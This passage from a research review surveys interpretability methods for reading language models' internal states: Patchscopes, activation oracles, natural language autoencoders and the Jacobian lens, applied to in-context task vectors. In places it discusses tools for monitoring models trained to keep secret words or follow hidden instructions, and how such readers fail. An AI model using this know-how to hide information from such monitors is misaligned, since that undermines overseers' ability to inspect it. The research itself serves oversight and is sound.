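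1. Run the model on the four antonym pairs and save the state at the last arrow after some middle layer.
2. Transform the saved state if necessary, for example by rescaling it.
3. Run the model on a second prompt with a placeholder, such as "The task ? is to", up to a chosen layer.
4. Replace the placeholder's state at that layer with the saved one, and let the model generate the rest.

If the model continues with "find the opposite of a word", the vector gave it enough to describe the task. In symbols, the replacement is

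h*_{i*,ℓ*} ← f(h_{i,ℓ})

Here h_{i,ℓ} is the saved state from position i and layer ℓ of the first prompt, f is the transformation, and h*_{i*,ℓ*} is the placeholder's state in the second prompt. The logit lens is the special case in which the vector is inserted unchanged at the last layer, so no further layers process it. Patchscopes can also insert the vector at a much earlier layer or into a larger model than the one it came from.

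Ghandeharioun and colleagues tried this on names and facts, not on in-context tasks. For the last token of "Alexander the Great", the descriptions changed across layers from Great Britain to the Great Depression and then to Alexander. On 12 sets of questions about facts and common sense, the method beat trained classifiers on six and did about as well on five others.

The layers after the insertion can add information. If the model writes that Alexander conquered Persia, the vector may have held only the name. This matters more with a task vector, because the vector might hold "hot", "cold", "tall" and "short" while the later layers supply the word "opposites". Ghandeharioun and colleagues therefore claim only that the later layers can decode the information from the vector, not that the vector stores all of it. They can guarantee that nothing from the first prompt reaches the description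 except through the vector, since the second run doesn't include that prompt.

### Descriptions of learned prompts

Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, used this method on vectors that trigger whole tasks. A continuous prompt is a sequence of vectors that takes the place of a prompt's first words. Training adjusts these vectors until they make a frozen model perform a task. Like a task vector, a continuous prompt triggers a task without a written instruction, but it comes from training on labelled examples, and in this study it consisted of 7 to 56 vectors.

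The researchers trained 12 such prompts for each task in two Llama models. The tasks included classifying sentences by sentiment and news articles by topic. Their second prompt listed descriptions of other classification tasks with their labels, then ended with one placeholder for each vector. They scored the model's continuation by its word overlap with reference descriptions and by the share of the task's labels it mentioned.

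The best continuations described the task accurately, for example "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative". For every task and prompt length, the descriptions improved as the continuous prompt's accuracy on its task increased. Longer prompts also gave better descriptions, perhaps because each vector had to encode less information.

This is consistent with the shared-vector account, which predicts that a vector good enough to drive the task should also support a good description. But the researchers saved each prompt at several points in training, and training could have improved both scores without either depending on the other. They suggest testing for causation by changing the description, turning it back into a continuous prompt, and checking whether the model's performance changes to match, but they did not run this test.

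The scoring was also lenient. Some descriptions that the researchers list as accurate include labels the task doesn't have, such as "neutral" for a task with only positive and negative sentences. Extra labels don't affect the label score. They may come from the model's general expectations about sentiment tasks, as they would if the model were making a plausible guess.

Continuous prompts have an advantage over task vectors as a test case because there are no demonstrations behind them in the prompt, so the model can't reconstruct the examples and infer the task from those. But the vectors must make the model produce the label words, so it could still pick up those words and guess the task from them. One description of the news task was just "Sports? Technology? Business? World?"

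In a further experiment, descriptions fitted the model's behaviour better than the official task did. The researchers trained prompts on a dataset in which certain words correlate with labels they shouldn't determine. When the description of a prompt included such a word, the model tended to over-predict the associated label. When it didn't, the bias was around zero on average. The shared-vector account predicts this kind of matching error, but here the researchers had inserted the vectors into a prompt designed to extract a description.

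### Splitting a task vector into features

Another way to describe a vector is to break it into parts and name each part. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each model state as a weighted sum of a few of them. Researchers name each feature from the text on which it is most active.

Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, 2025) tried to get a model, mainly Gemma 1 2B, to describe task vectors placed in its prompt. Their method for making and applying task vectors falls between the two from 2023. They averaged the residual stream at the arrows over many prompts and added the average to a prompt without demonstrations.

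Ordinary decomposition with the autoencoder failed. It returned more than ten features for a typical vector, most of them irrelevant to the task, and the vector rebuilt from these features worked noticeably worse than the original. This is partly because an autoencoder learns from single states, whereas this kind of task vector is an average of many states and is unlike anything in the training data. A slower method, which searches for the best few features for each vector separately, also failed.

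The researchers' solution, which they call task vector cleaning, judges features by what they do. It starts from the autoencoder's weights θ and builds a vector v_θ from them. It then adds v_θ to prompts without demonstrations and measures how badly the model predicts the right answers. Finally, it adjusts the weights to minimize

L(θ) = NLL(v_θ) + λ Σ_i |θ_i|

NLL, the negative log-likelihood of the right answers, measures prediction error, and the second term adds a penalty for every unit of weight. A feature is therefore kept only if it reduces the error by more than its penalty. Across several models and autoencoders, cleaning removed 50 to 80% of the active features and kept the vector's effect.

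Many of the surviving features were clearly related to their task. Kharlapenko and colleagues call them task-execution features, because they are most active just before the model carries out the task. In the phrase "hot and cold", the antonym feature is active on "and". In prompts with demonstrations, about 90% of these features' activation fell on the arrows. When the researchers added each feature by itself, most improved only one task, although related translation tasks shared a feature.

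The researchers then found task-detection features, which are active earlier in the prompt, where a demonstration has just completed the task. Disabling the detection features also disabled the execution features.

Given this division, a model asked for the rule might use the detection features, which register that "cold" is the opposite of "hot", rather than the execution features, which prepare it to produce an opposite. In that case, altering the vector at the arrows would not change the stated rule. To test this, an experimenter would have to disable the execution features and leave the detection features intact, because disabling the detection features also affects the execution features.

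The cleaning procedure makes it harder to find a name for the task inside the vector. It keeps only features that help the model give the right answer, so it would remove a feature that represents the word "opposite" but doesn't help. People named the surviving features by reading the texts that activate them, so the names are not evidence that the model could name its own task.

### Small adapters for a frozen model

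Untrained patching is unreliable because its results depend on how strongly the experimenter inserts the vector. At the wrong strength, a model can write a fluent description that has nothing to do with the vector. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, therefore trained a small adapter that prepares the vector and left the model itself unchanged. Their simplest adapter that worked well is

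f(h) = αh + b

where α is one number and b is one vector. For Llama-3.1-8B, this comes to only 4,097 trainable numbers. The training signal is a set of vectors with known labels, and training makes the right label more likely when the model reads the adapted vector. Some of the vectors were features from sparse autoencoders. Others were topic vectors, which the researchers made by running prompts such as "Tell me about" followed by the title of a Wikipedia article and subtracting the average state.

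For topics not seen in training, a larger adapter with a full matrix in place of α produced descriptions that matched the right topic more closely than any other 83% of the time, compared with 0.04% without an adapter. When the researchers allowed six attempts at different strengths, the rates rose to 94% with the adapter and 1% without one.

The vector b accounted for about 85% of the improvement in training on autoencoder features. Since b is the same for every input, it can't contain anything about the particular vector. It must help in a general way, for example by making the model treat the input as something to describe.

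An adapter trained on one kind of vector may not work on another. For autoencoder features, the table shows how often a text that the model wrote from the description activated the feature:

| Adapter | Trained on | Text activates the feature | Right topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 1% |
| αh + b | Autoencoder features | 46% | 9% |
| αh + b | Topics | 39% | 79% |
| Full matrix | Topics | 22% | 94% |

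The adapter that was most accurate on topic vectors did worse than no adapter on feature vectors. An adapter's success on topic vectors is therefore weak evidence that it will work on task vectors, which are a third kind.

The quality of the description also depends on which model does the reading. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* trained the whole reader rather than just an adapter, and found that Llama-3.1-8B learned to describe its own states better than other models did. Its descriptions predicted where in a text a given direction would be active with a correlation of 0.50, compared with 0.21 for Qwen3-8B and 0.13 for Llama-3.1-70B. But the 70B model's score rose to 0.34 when the researchers first trained a conversion between the two Llama models' states. Much of the advantage may therefore come from a compatible format rather than self-knowledge.

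### Activation Oracles

An adapter always answers the same question. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned language models to answer any question about another model's states. The experimenter writes a prompt with placeholders and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", and adds the states at the placeholders:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The formula rescales the inserted vector v to the same length as the placeholder's state h before adding them. If h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v is (0, 20), the oracle receives (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9). Making v ten times longer would give the same result, so the experimenter doesn't need to search for the right strength.

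The oracle is trained to give the right answer to each of about a million questions. Some are about the instructions the target model received, others are yes-or-no questions about a text, and the largest group requires the oracle to predict the words before or after the place the states came from.

The main tests used models that other researchers had trained to keep a secret. In one test, the model gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another, the target models had learned to follow hidden instructions, and the oracle scored 59% against 52%.

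In *Building Better Activation Oracles* (June 2026), Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues changed how the oracle is trained. Their most effective change was a new set of training questions. A language model split another model's written reasoning in two and wrote questions about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first. The oracle received only states from the first part. The researchers also used text that the target model had written, combined states from several layers, and inserted them more strongly. On their own tests, where 0 is chance, the score rose from 0.24 to 0.44. The oracle gave less vague answers and invented fewer details, though it still invents them often.

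### Natural language autoencoders

Adapters and oracles both need examples for which someone already knows the answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed this requirement in work at Anthropic that appeared in May. They use two copies of the target model. The verbalizer V reads a state h and writes a description of it. The reconstructor R sees only the description and tries to rebuild the state. Training minimizes the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt state:

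L = E ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

A description scores better when the reconstructor can use it to produce a vector closer to h. This objective does not require readable English, and in early runs the text sometimes became gibberish while the reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first train both copies on summaries of text that Claude wrote, and they penalize the verbalizer for moving too far from that style.

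After this preparation, the descriptions typically accounted for 30 to 40% of the variance in the model's states. Full training raised this to between 60 and 80%. The descriptions also make a substantial number of false claims about the text, and the rate stayed about the same throughout training. A claim is more reliable if it concerns the general theme rather than a specific detail, or if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens.

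Researchers can use the reconstructor to test a description causally, as Ramati and colleagues had suggested for continuous prompts. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its state at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, edited the related words to match, rebuilt a state from each version of the description, and steered the model with the difference between the two states. About half the time, the second line then ended in "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit".

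Another experiment used a prompt in which even numbers earned a reward but the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made Opus give odd numbers more often. Unlike the mouse result, this one can't come from the edit simply pushing a new word into the answer, because the edit didn't mention odd numbers.

### Task vectors as an untested case

No published work appears to have tested adapters, Activation Oracles or natural language autoencoders on in-context task vectors or function vectors. These methods have succeeded in describing topics, secret words, hidden instructions and plans, rather than rules that a model learned from demonstrations in its prompt.

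Such a test may run into trouble. The autoencoders for language, like sparse autoencoders, learn from whole states at single positions, and the sparse ones failed on averaged task vectors. A function vector is even less like an ordinary state, because it contains only the outputs of selected heads. Oracles also seem to need several states at once, and a task vector would give them only one vector. When Bauer and colleagues asked why a model was about to change its mind, the original oracle averaged 1.3 out of 5 with only the final state and 2.1 with the last 50.

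The topic vectors of Pepper and colleagues are the closest match, since they are made by subtracting an average from a state, much as Nadaf makes task vectors. A natural next experiment would be to train an adapter on some tasks and test it on others, since Todd and colleagues provide dozens of tasks with obvious names.

### A reader that works out the rule for itself

An oracle given the state at the last arrow could recover the demonstrations and infer "antonyms" from them, even if the target model had formed no representation of the rule. Any decoder has this risk, but it is greater for an oracle, which was trained to recover nearby text on hundreds of thousands of examples.

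Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, call this text inversion. Their most direct test used short phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that could appear in a solution whether or not the problem had supplied all the necessary information. The oracle examined identical tokens for both problems, but the target model's states differed because one problem was complete and the other was not. In 53 of 54 cases, the oracle gave the same answer for both, and it never identified the missing information.

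They also edited a model's earlier reasoning so that the model changed its mind at the same words but for a new reason. Whenever the oracle correctly updated its answer, it was repeating a keyword that appeared just before those words.

These results may understate what oracles can detect. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles often answer "No" whatever the question, so comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" is more informative than looking at the answers. On one test for flattery, an oracle's answers were right only half the time, but its probabilities favored "Yes" more strongly for a true case than for a false one 83% of the time. The identical-text test could have missed a small difference in the same way.

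Jakkli and colleagues also report a success that text inversion can't easily explain. They steered a model with a vector for pirates, so weakly that another language model detected no change in the text, but the oracle detected the shift by reading the model's states. The test resembles reading a function vector after someone adds it to a prompt, though detecting a concept like pirates is much easier than describing an unfamiliar rule.

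### Models that process identical text

A stronger control keeps the whole text the same and changes the model. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) took four base models and fine-tuned three copies of each to hide the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". They gave all three copies the same prompts, which contained none of these words, and had the base model's original verbalizer describe the copies' states.

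On these shared texts, the descriptions named the copy's own secret word at 12 to 25% of positions and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. A verbalizer that only reconstructed the text would have given the same answer for all three copies, so this one must have used something that fine-tuning had put into the states.

This control is hard to copy for in-context learning. The secret words were in the models' weights, but an in-context rule comes from the text, so changing the rule normally means changing the text too. With patching, an experimenter could keep the text the same by running the model twice on "simple →" without demonstrations, once with an antonym vector inserted and once with a synonym vector. The reader would then be given a state from a later layer of each run. But the inserted vectors could still contain information about the demonstrations they came from, which the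 experimenter would also have to account for.

### Averaging and shuffling

Averaging over many prompts removes some traces of the individual demonstrations. A vector from a single prompt may clearly preserve a pair such as "hot → cold", but a function vector blends about 1,000 demonstrations, so a reader has little chance of recovering any one pair from it.

However, what all the prompts have in common remains, including the kind of words they use. Antonym prompts contain many adjectives with obvious opposites. A reader that detects hot and cold, tall and short, and early and late could guess "opposites" without any information about which word leads to which.

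The shuffled prompts of Todd and colleagues provide a check because they keep the vocabulary but not the pairing of inputs with outputs. If a reader describes the average state from shuffled prompts as "opposites" as readily as the average from intact ones, it is probably relying on the vocabulary. The experimenter should also test how well each vector triggers the task, since the target model may infer some tasks even from shuffled prompts.

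Artificial labelling rules would make an even better test. In *Beyond Prediction*, every item uses the same attributes and levels, and only the labels reveal which attributes matter. To infer such a rule from the examples, a reader would have to recover dozens of items with their correct labels, which seems a lot to get from one vector. A correct description would therefore be good evidence that the state contains the rule, but these rules may not form a single vector, so a failure would be hard to interpret.

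Cases where the target model gets the rule wrong would be the most informative. If the model negates words instead of giving their opposites, a reader that reconstructs the demonstrations should still describe the task as giving opposites, while a reader that finds the rule the model is following should describe it as adding a negation.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

Even without text inversion, there is a problem with how a natural language autoencoder's descriptions are judged. Anthropic's public announcement of the method, *natural language autoencoders*, counts an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this standard can't show whether an explanation is true. A description that identifies a state well enough to rebuild it can still be wrong about what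 the state does.

A description of the arrow's state might have two parts, "a list of short adjectives joined by arrows, beginning with hot and cold" and "the model is looking for an opposite". The first part may be enough for the reconstructor to reconstruct the right state. If so, deleting the second part would barely change the score. Replacing it with the false claim "the model is looking for a rhyme" would lower the score only as far as the new words moved the rebuilt vector away from the original, because the score doesn't penalize falsehood itself.

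In a related test in May, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had deleted single claims from descriptions and found that deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. Among false claims, deleting one related to the text did more damage than deleting an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the right subject. The deleted claims were also all about the text rather than what the model was doing with it.

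The obvious objection is that editing a description changed what the model did in the rabbit and reward experiments. Šekrst and Geld answer it in a footnote. They accept that the edited words pointed to a state that influences the output, but the evidence for this influence came from steering the model and watching the result. A false description that pointed to the same state would have had an equally high reconstruction score.

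This seems right as a criticism of the score. Šekrst and Geld also complain that independent checks are missing where people need them most, for example when a model may be hiding its goals. This applies much less to in-context tasks, where anyone can see whether the model has produced an opposite or a synonym. They suggest the appropriate check for these tasks. The experimenter changes "opposite" to "synonym" in the description, rebuilds a state from each version, and adds the difference to the model at the arrow. If the completions turn into synonyms, that part of the description refers to something that drives the task. If the two rebuilt states are the same, the score never supported the word "opposite".

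Different readers also describe the same state differently. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gave the same states to an oracle and a verbalizer and found that their answers shared only a minority of their concepts. Both answers could be partly right, since a state contains many things, but each depends on the reader's training as well as on the state.

### From a readable vector to an ordinary answer

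A reader that passed all these controls on a task vector would show that the vector contains extractable information about the rule, but the model might still not use that information when simply asked for the rule.

These methods make it easier for a model to describe a vector than an ordinary question does. Pepper and colleagues take vectors from layer 19 of a 32-layer model and insert them before the first layer, so the model can use all its layers to describe them. When answering an ordinary question, the model would have only the layers after 19 to retrieve such a vector from the arrow and describe it, which may be too few. Experimenters could test this with Patchscopes by inserting the vector at the layer it came from, or a later one, and checking whether the model can still describe it.

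In an ordinary run, the model also has the demonstrations in its prompt. Inferring the rule from "hot → cold" may be easier for it than decoding a vector, even if it could do either. A model given only the vector can't use demonstrations, so its success doesn't show which source a model uses when both are available.

If the model failed to describe the vector, that would not rule out the shared-vector account either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that some information may be in a form a verbalizer can't express.

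A reader would still be useful in the experiment that swaps a synonym vector into the antonym prompt, because it could check whether the swapped states support the description "synonyms". If they do, and the model completes the pairs with synonyms but answers "opposites" when asked for the rule, then the states held information that could be put into words, and the model didn't use it when stating the rule.

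## Whether reporting and using information share a representation

A model that both uses and reports a piece of information may draw on one internal representation for both, or on a separate one for each. Two studies from July 2026 seem to give opposite answers. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found that the directions Claude models report from also feed their silent reasoning. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) found one set of directions that controls the colour a model reports and another that controls the conclusion it draws from that colour. These studies are the closest available evidence, though neither is about rules that a model learns from demonstrations.

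### The average effect of a state on later words

The logit lens decodes an intermediate state as if the remaining layers left it unchanged. Gurnee and colleagues wanted to know which words a state makes the model more likely to output, now or later, so they estimated what the remaining layers usually do.

Suppose we nudge the state at position t after layer ℓ. The nudge passes through the later layers and shifts the final state at t and at every later position t′. For a small nudge, the shift is roughly the nudge multiplied by a matrix of slopes, called the Jacobian. The slopes for a single prompt reflect whatever the model happens to be doing there, so the researchers averaged them over positions and over 1,000 stretches of ordinary text:

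J_ℓ = E[∂h_{final,t′} / ∂h_{ℓ,t}], for t′ ≥ t

The Jacobian lens applies this average matrix to a state and then uses the model's own output layer:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The logit lens is the special case where J_ℓ leaves the state unchanged. In the toy model from earlier, the output layer scored "sad" at 1.3 and "glad" at 0.2 for the state (1, −1). Suppose a middle layer stores the same information as (−1, 1), and the later layers usually swap the two numbers. The logit lens would score "sad" at −1.3 and "glad" at −0.2, wrongly favouring "glad". The Jacobian lens swaps the numbers first and recovers the original scores.

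Gurnee and colleagues compared the Jacobian lens, the logit lens and the tuned lens on six sets of prompts where the model has to work out an intermediate word that it never writes. The Jacobian lens found the word more often than the other two on all six sets. The tuned lens, which is trained to match the model's final prediction, tended to skip the intermediate word and show the answer. The Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token, which is not its purpose.

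An average slope can still miss a lot. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, worked out what the averaging amounts to. Let f be the function that takes an intermediate state h to the average of the final states that follow. The best straight-line approximation to f has the slope

W* = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹

and if the states follow a Gaussian distribution, the average Jacobian equals W* exactly. Real states aren't Gaussian and f isn't a straight line, so the lens has two sources of error. In Qwen3-8B, both errors grew with the distance from the output, which helps explain why the lens gives mostly noise in early layers.

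A straight-line approximation can miss a strong effect. For example, if a word's score depends on h² and h is as often negative as positive, the slope 2h averages to zero. The lens would show nothing, although the state strongly affects the word.

Yan, Ding and colleagues also found that a small minority of position pairs accounts for most of the average. These are mainly pairs where the affected token is the current one or close to it, and pairs involving a few positions that influence many others or receive influence from many others. An arrow in a list of demonstrations may be dozens of tokens away from the sentence that states the rule, so the lens could miss a vector whose only effect on words comes that late.

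### A small part of the state

Each token in the vocabulary has its own direction at each layer, a row of W_U J_ℓ. There are more tokens than numbers in the residual stream, so some combination of these directions could produce almost any state. To pick out something narrower, Gurnee and colleagues allow only a few directions at a time, with no negative weights:

h_J = Σ_{i∈S} a_i v_i, with a_i ≥ 0 and at most k directions in S

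The value of k is usually 25 or less. The J-space is the set of all vectors that can be built this way, and h_J is the vector in it closest to the state h. The J-space typically accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's states.

The researchers test what these directions do by swapping the amounts of two of them in a state and leaving the rest of the state unchanged. For example, if the state is (3, 0.5, 7), and the direction for "soccer" is the first coordinate and the direction for "rugby" is the second, the swap gives (0.5, 3, 7). Real directions overlap, so the researchers first solve for how much of each is present.

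In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, their main model, to think of an item from a category such as sports and then name it. Before Sonnet answered, the lens showed "Soccer". When the researchers replaced "Soccer" with "Rugby" at every position, Sonnet named rugby.

The researchers then split a fuller representation of each item into its J-space part and the remainder. The J-space part held only 6 to 7% of the variance, but swapping along it put the new item among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time. Swapping the word directions themselves did so 88% of the time. Swapping along the remainder, at the same strength as the J-space swap, did so only 5% of the time, and this effect fell to zero when the researchers also stopped the remainder from changing the J-space in later layers.

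This result follows partly from the definition of the J-space. The J-space consists of directions that make words more likely, so what remains after removing them should be bad at making the model say a word. The experiment confirms that the lens finds directions the report depends on, but it is weaker evidence that the model handles reporting differently from other uses of the same information.

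### Reporting an inserted concept

A variant of concept injection, a method from Jack Lindsey's earlier work on introspection, avoids part of this problem by separating the insertion from the report. The researchers tell the model that someone may have implanted a thought in its activations and ask it to report what it detects. They insert a word direction while the model reads this message, then check what it names in its reply.

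Inserting the direction for "lightning" made Sonnet name lightning, and the method worked in most trials over 100 concepts. Sonnet didn't write the word before the point in its reply where a report was due, so the direction didn't simply push "lightning" into whatever came next. The non-J-space part of a concept produced few reports, even at several times the strength.

The researchers also found a set of attention heads that copy J-space content from one position to another. Disabling the top 1% of these heads lowered the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%, while disabling random heads at the same layers did not lower it. The shared-vector account depends on a route like this, because a vector at an arrow can affect a stated rule only if attention carries it there.

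When the researchers inserted nothing but made Sonnet begin by claiming to have detected a thought, its most likely next word was "elephant". The lens had already shown "elephant" while Sonnet was reading the message. An outsider would call this answer a guess, and it was wrong as a report of an implanted thought, but it seems to have come from an internal state. Plausible guesses about a rule could also come from an internal state, so showing that a stated rule depends on one wouldn't show that the state plays any part in performing the task.

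The prompt also doesn't make Sonnet use the inserted concept, "lightning", before reporting it, whereas a task vector is interesting because it already drives the completions.

### The same word in several computations

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the J-space also matters for reasoning by using prompts that need an unstated intermediate step. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet has to identify the animal as a spider and then recall that spiders have eight legs. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, and replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

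Across 50 prompts of this kind, the swap produced the matching new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate word took effect earlier than swapping the answers directly, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This is evidence that the direction for "spider" doesn't simply contain some of "8", because the two swaps should then work at the same depth.

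This experiment is also a fairer test of the J-space than the sport-naming one, because the scored word is not the swapped word. The researchers built a representation of each intermediate concept without using the lens and split it in two. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer in 61% of 90 prompts, and swapping the rest changed it in 28%. When they held the concept's J-space coordinates fixed, swapping the rest changed the answer in only 6%. So a small part of the state accounts for most of the effect on reasoning as well as on reports.

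Swapping the direction for "France" with the one for "China" changed Sonnet's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to match China. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, argues that if each type of question drew on its own copy of the country, the edit could have changed only one of the answers. The result is reasonable evidence for a common format, since the same direction worked for each question. It doesn't show that there is only one copy, because the researchers made the swap at every position over a band of layers, so it could have changed several copies at once.

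The wider results are also more mixed than the France example. Across countries, months, animals and number words, the swap gave the right new answer in 76 of 192 cases, and in 101 at double strength. At normal strength, it succeeded in 42 of 48 cases for countries and in none of 48 for number words. It tended to fail where the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space. The model may represent small numbers some other way, which could matter for rules that involve counting.

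### Using a property without its name

Other experiments separate tasks that depend on the J-space from tasks that don't. In one, Sonnet read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while it processed the question. When asked which language the passage was in, Sonnet answered French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed a French sentence inserted into the text. Results were similar across eight passages.

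This looks a lot like the outcome that the separate-inference account allows for rules, where an intervention changes the statement but not the performance. It also partly resembles the proposed test of the shared-vector account, because the report followed an internal change even though the Spanish text was still in the prompt.

But the swap doesn't show where "Spanish" came from. The researchers made it at the question, so it would have replaced "Spanish" whether the model had stored the language while reading the passage or worked it out again when asked. Both routes may produce the same direction for the word. Swapping "opposite" for "similar" at the end of a list of antonyms would have the same problem, because it could change the stated rule even if the model had inferred that rule afresh from the pairs.

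In another experiment, the information appeared in the J-space only when Sonnet had to report it. Sonnet read text with lines of a regular width. When it only had to continue the text, it broke the line at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When it had to give the number of characters, numbers appeared, and replacing values in the forties with values in the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65. The same replacement had no effect on where it broke the line. The pattern held across 11 passages.

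In the closest parallel to applying and stating a rule, Sonnet was asked either for the next word of a text or for a property of the same text, such as its tense. In a passage where the next word had to be an adjective, Sonnet gave one, but the word "adjective" never appeared in the lens. When Sonnet was asked for the part of speech instead, "adjective" appeared at three positions in the passage. Tense, British spelling and the grammatical number of an upcoming clause gave similar results. Sonnet used the property correctly in each case, but the property's name was mostly absent from the lens unless the question asked for the property.

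If this carries over to in-context learning, a model could complete "happy →" using the relation between the words without representing the word "opposite" at the arrow. But the question came before the passage here, so it could affect how Sonnet read the passage. In most tests of articulation, the question comes after the demonstrations, so it can't change the states at the arrows. The model would then have to produce the relation's name at the question, from whatever the earlier states contain.

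A related experiment suggests that names and properties have partly separate representations. The researchers trained probes to detect a property, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, using only what lies outside the J-space. A real past-tense sentence raised the tense probe's output by about six standard deviations, but "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking. When the researchers told Sonnet to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was Python, "Python" rose in the ranking, but the output of the probe for real Python code barely changed. A model can hold a label that doesn't match its representation of the text, which is one way a stated rule might be wrong.

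### Do in-context tasks need the J-space?

Whether this evidence favours the shared-vector account depends on which group in-context tasks belong to. If a model completes antonyms using word directions, as it does in multi-step reasoning, the same directions could easily supply the stated rule. If it completes them the way it breaks lines, word directions may play little part in the completions.

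Gurnee and colleagues tested a model on 14 tasks after removing the ten most active J-space directions at each position over a range of layers. They kept the directions for words that the intact model was about to output, so that the removal would affect reasoning more than output. Performance on sentiment classification, picking the odd one out and multiple-choice questions hardly changed, but performance on analogies, translation and multi-step questions fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5.

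Word-pair tasks such as antonyms and translation look more like the second group, while a rule that sorts items into two labels looks more like the first. That split would be awkward for the shared-vector account, because the rules that models state worst would have the least connection to the J-space. But this grouping is a guess based on how the tasks look. The researchers have no way to predict whether a new task will need the J-space, and a task's name doesn't indicate how much the model relies on the demonstrations.

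The effect of removing a representation also depends on the layer. In an experiment with 63 descriptions, such as one that mentions croissants and the Louvre, Sonnet had to name either the country described or a different one. Removing the "France" direction in later layers made Sonnet less likely to say "France" under both instructions. When the researchers removed it in earlier layers, Sonnet could still name France but became about five times as likely to say it when told not to. So even for a single word, avoiding it relies on an early representation that saying it doesn't need. Experimenters who disable a task vector could therefore reach different conclusions about reporting depending on which layers they choose.

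### Values, operations and bags of words

Most of the successful swaps change the input to an operation. For example, one replaces "France" with "China", but the model still gives a capital. A rule such as "give the opposite" is itself an operation.

In the nearest case, the model chose between two options. The prompt showed a history of choices ending in A, said that the last outcome had made the model happy or sad, and told it to consider whether to repeat or switch. The lens showed "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one. Swapping these directions changed the choice from A to B and from B to A. The directions determine what the model does with the previous choice, so they come close to an operation. But the prompt named both strategies, the experiment covered only two prompts, and nobody asked the model to describe what it was doing.

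In another example from the study, Sonnet had to give the opposite of "small" in Chinese, and the lens showed the English word "opposite", followed by "big". Replacing "big" and "bigger" with "long" and "longer" made Sonnet answer with the Chinese word for "long". This swap changed the answer but not the relation. Replacing "opposite" with "similar" would be more informative about rules, although the prompt stated the relation, so the model didn't have to infer it from examples.

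The lens is limited in what it could show about more complicated rules because it has directions only for single tokens. The word "blackmail", for example, appears as "black". Gurnee and colleagues extended the lens to about 12,700 common words by averaging the model's states just before each word was due. This version let them swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven and change a composer's nationality from Russian to German, but it sometimes skipped to the final answer, as the tuned lens does.

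Even with a longer vocabulary, the lens gives a list of words without showing how they fit together. It would give the same list for "HELPS if x1 is low and x2 is high" and "HELPS if x1 is high and x2 is low". A model might therefore hold all the right words for a rule but state it wrongly because it combines them wrongly, and the lens wouldn't show the error. The researchers also report that some lists make no sense to them, and they don't know why.

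### Function vectors through the Jacobian lens

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (September 2026) applies the Jacobian lens to function vectors, whereas the main J-space experiments don't involve task vectors. It builds each vector from the difference between an attention head's average output on a task and its expected output in ordinary text. In GPT-2, adding the vector for country capitals made the model name a capital on all 120 test queries, but it named the correct one only once.

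The researchers then applied the lens to the contribution of the best head for each task and recorded the ranks of four groups of words. The table gives median ranks, where lower is better, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens for GPT-2 and about 256,000 for Gemma-2.

| Words | GPT-2, capitals | Gemma-2, capitals | GPT-2, past tense | Gemma-2, past tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in the demonstrations | 9 | 23 | 44 | 3,028 |
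| Answers to the test queries | 37 | 52 | 265 | 1,550 |
| Other words of the same kind | 34 | 89 | 1,446 | – |
| Unrelated words | about 21,000 | – | – | – |

This is close to a direct test of Dong and colleagues' blended-demonstration theory, which would check whether a vector favours the answers in its own prompts over other answers of the same type. In GPT-2 it does, by a wide margin for past tenses. But capitals that appeared nowhere in the task also rank near the top of the vocabulary, so the vector contains more than a record of the demonstrations.

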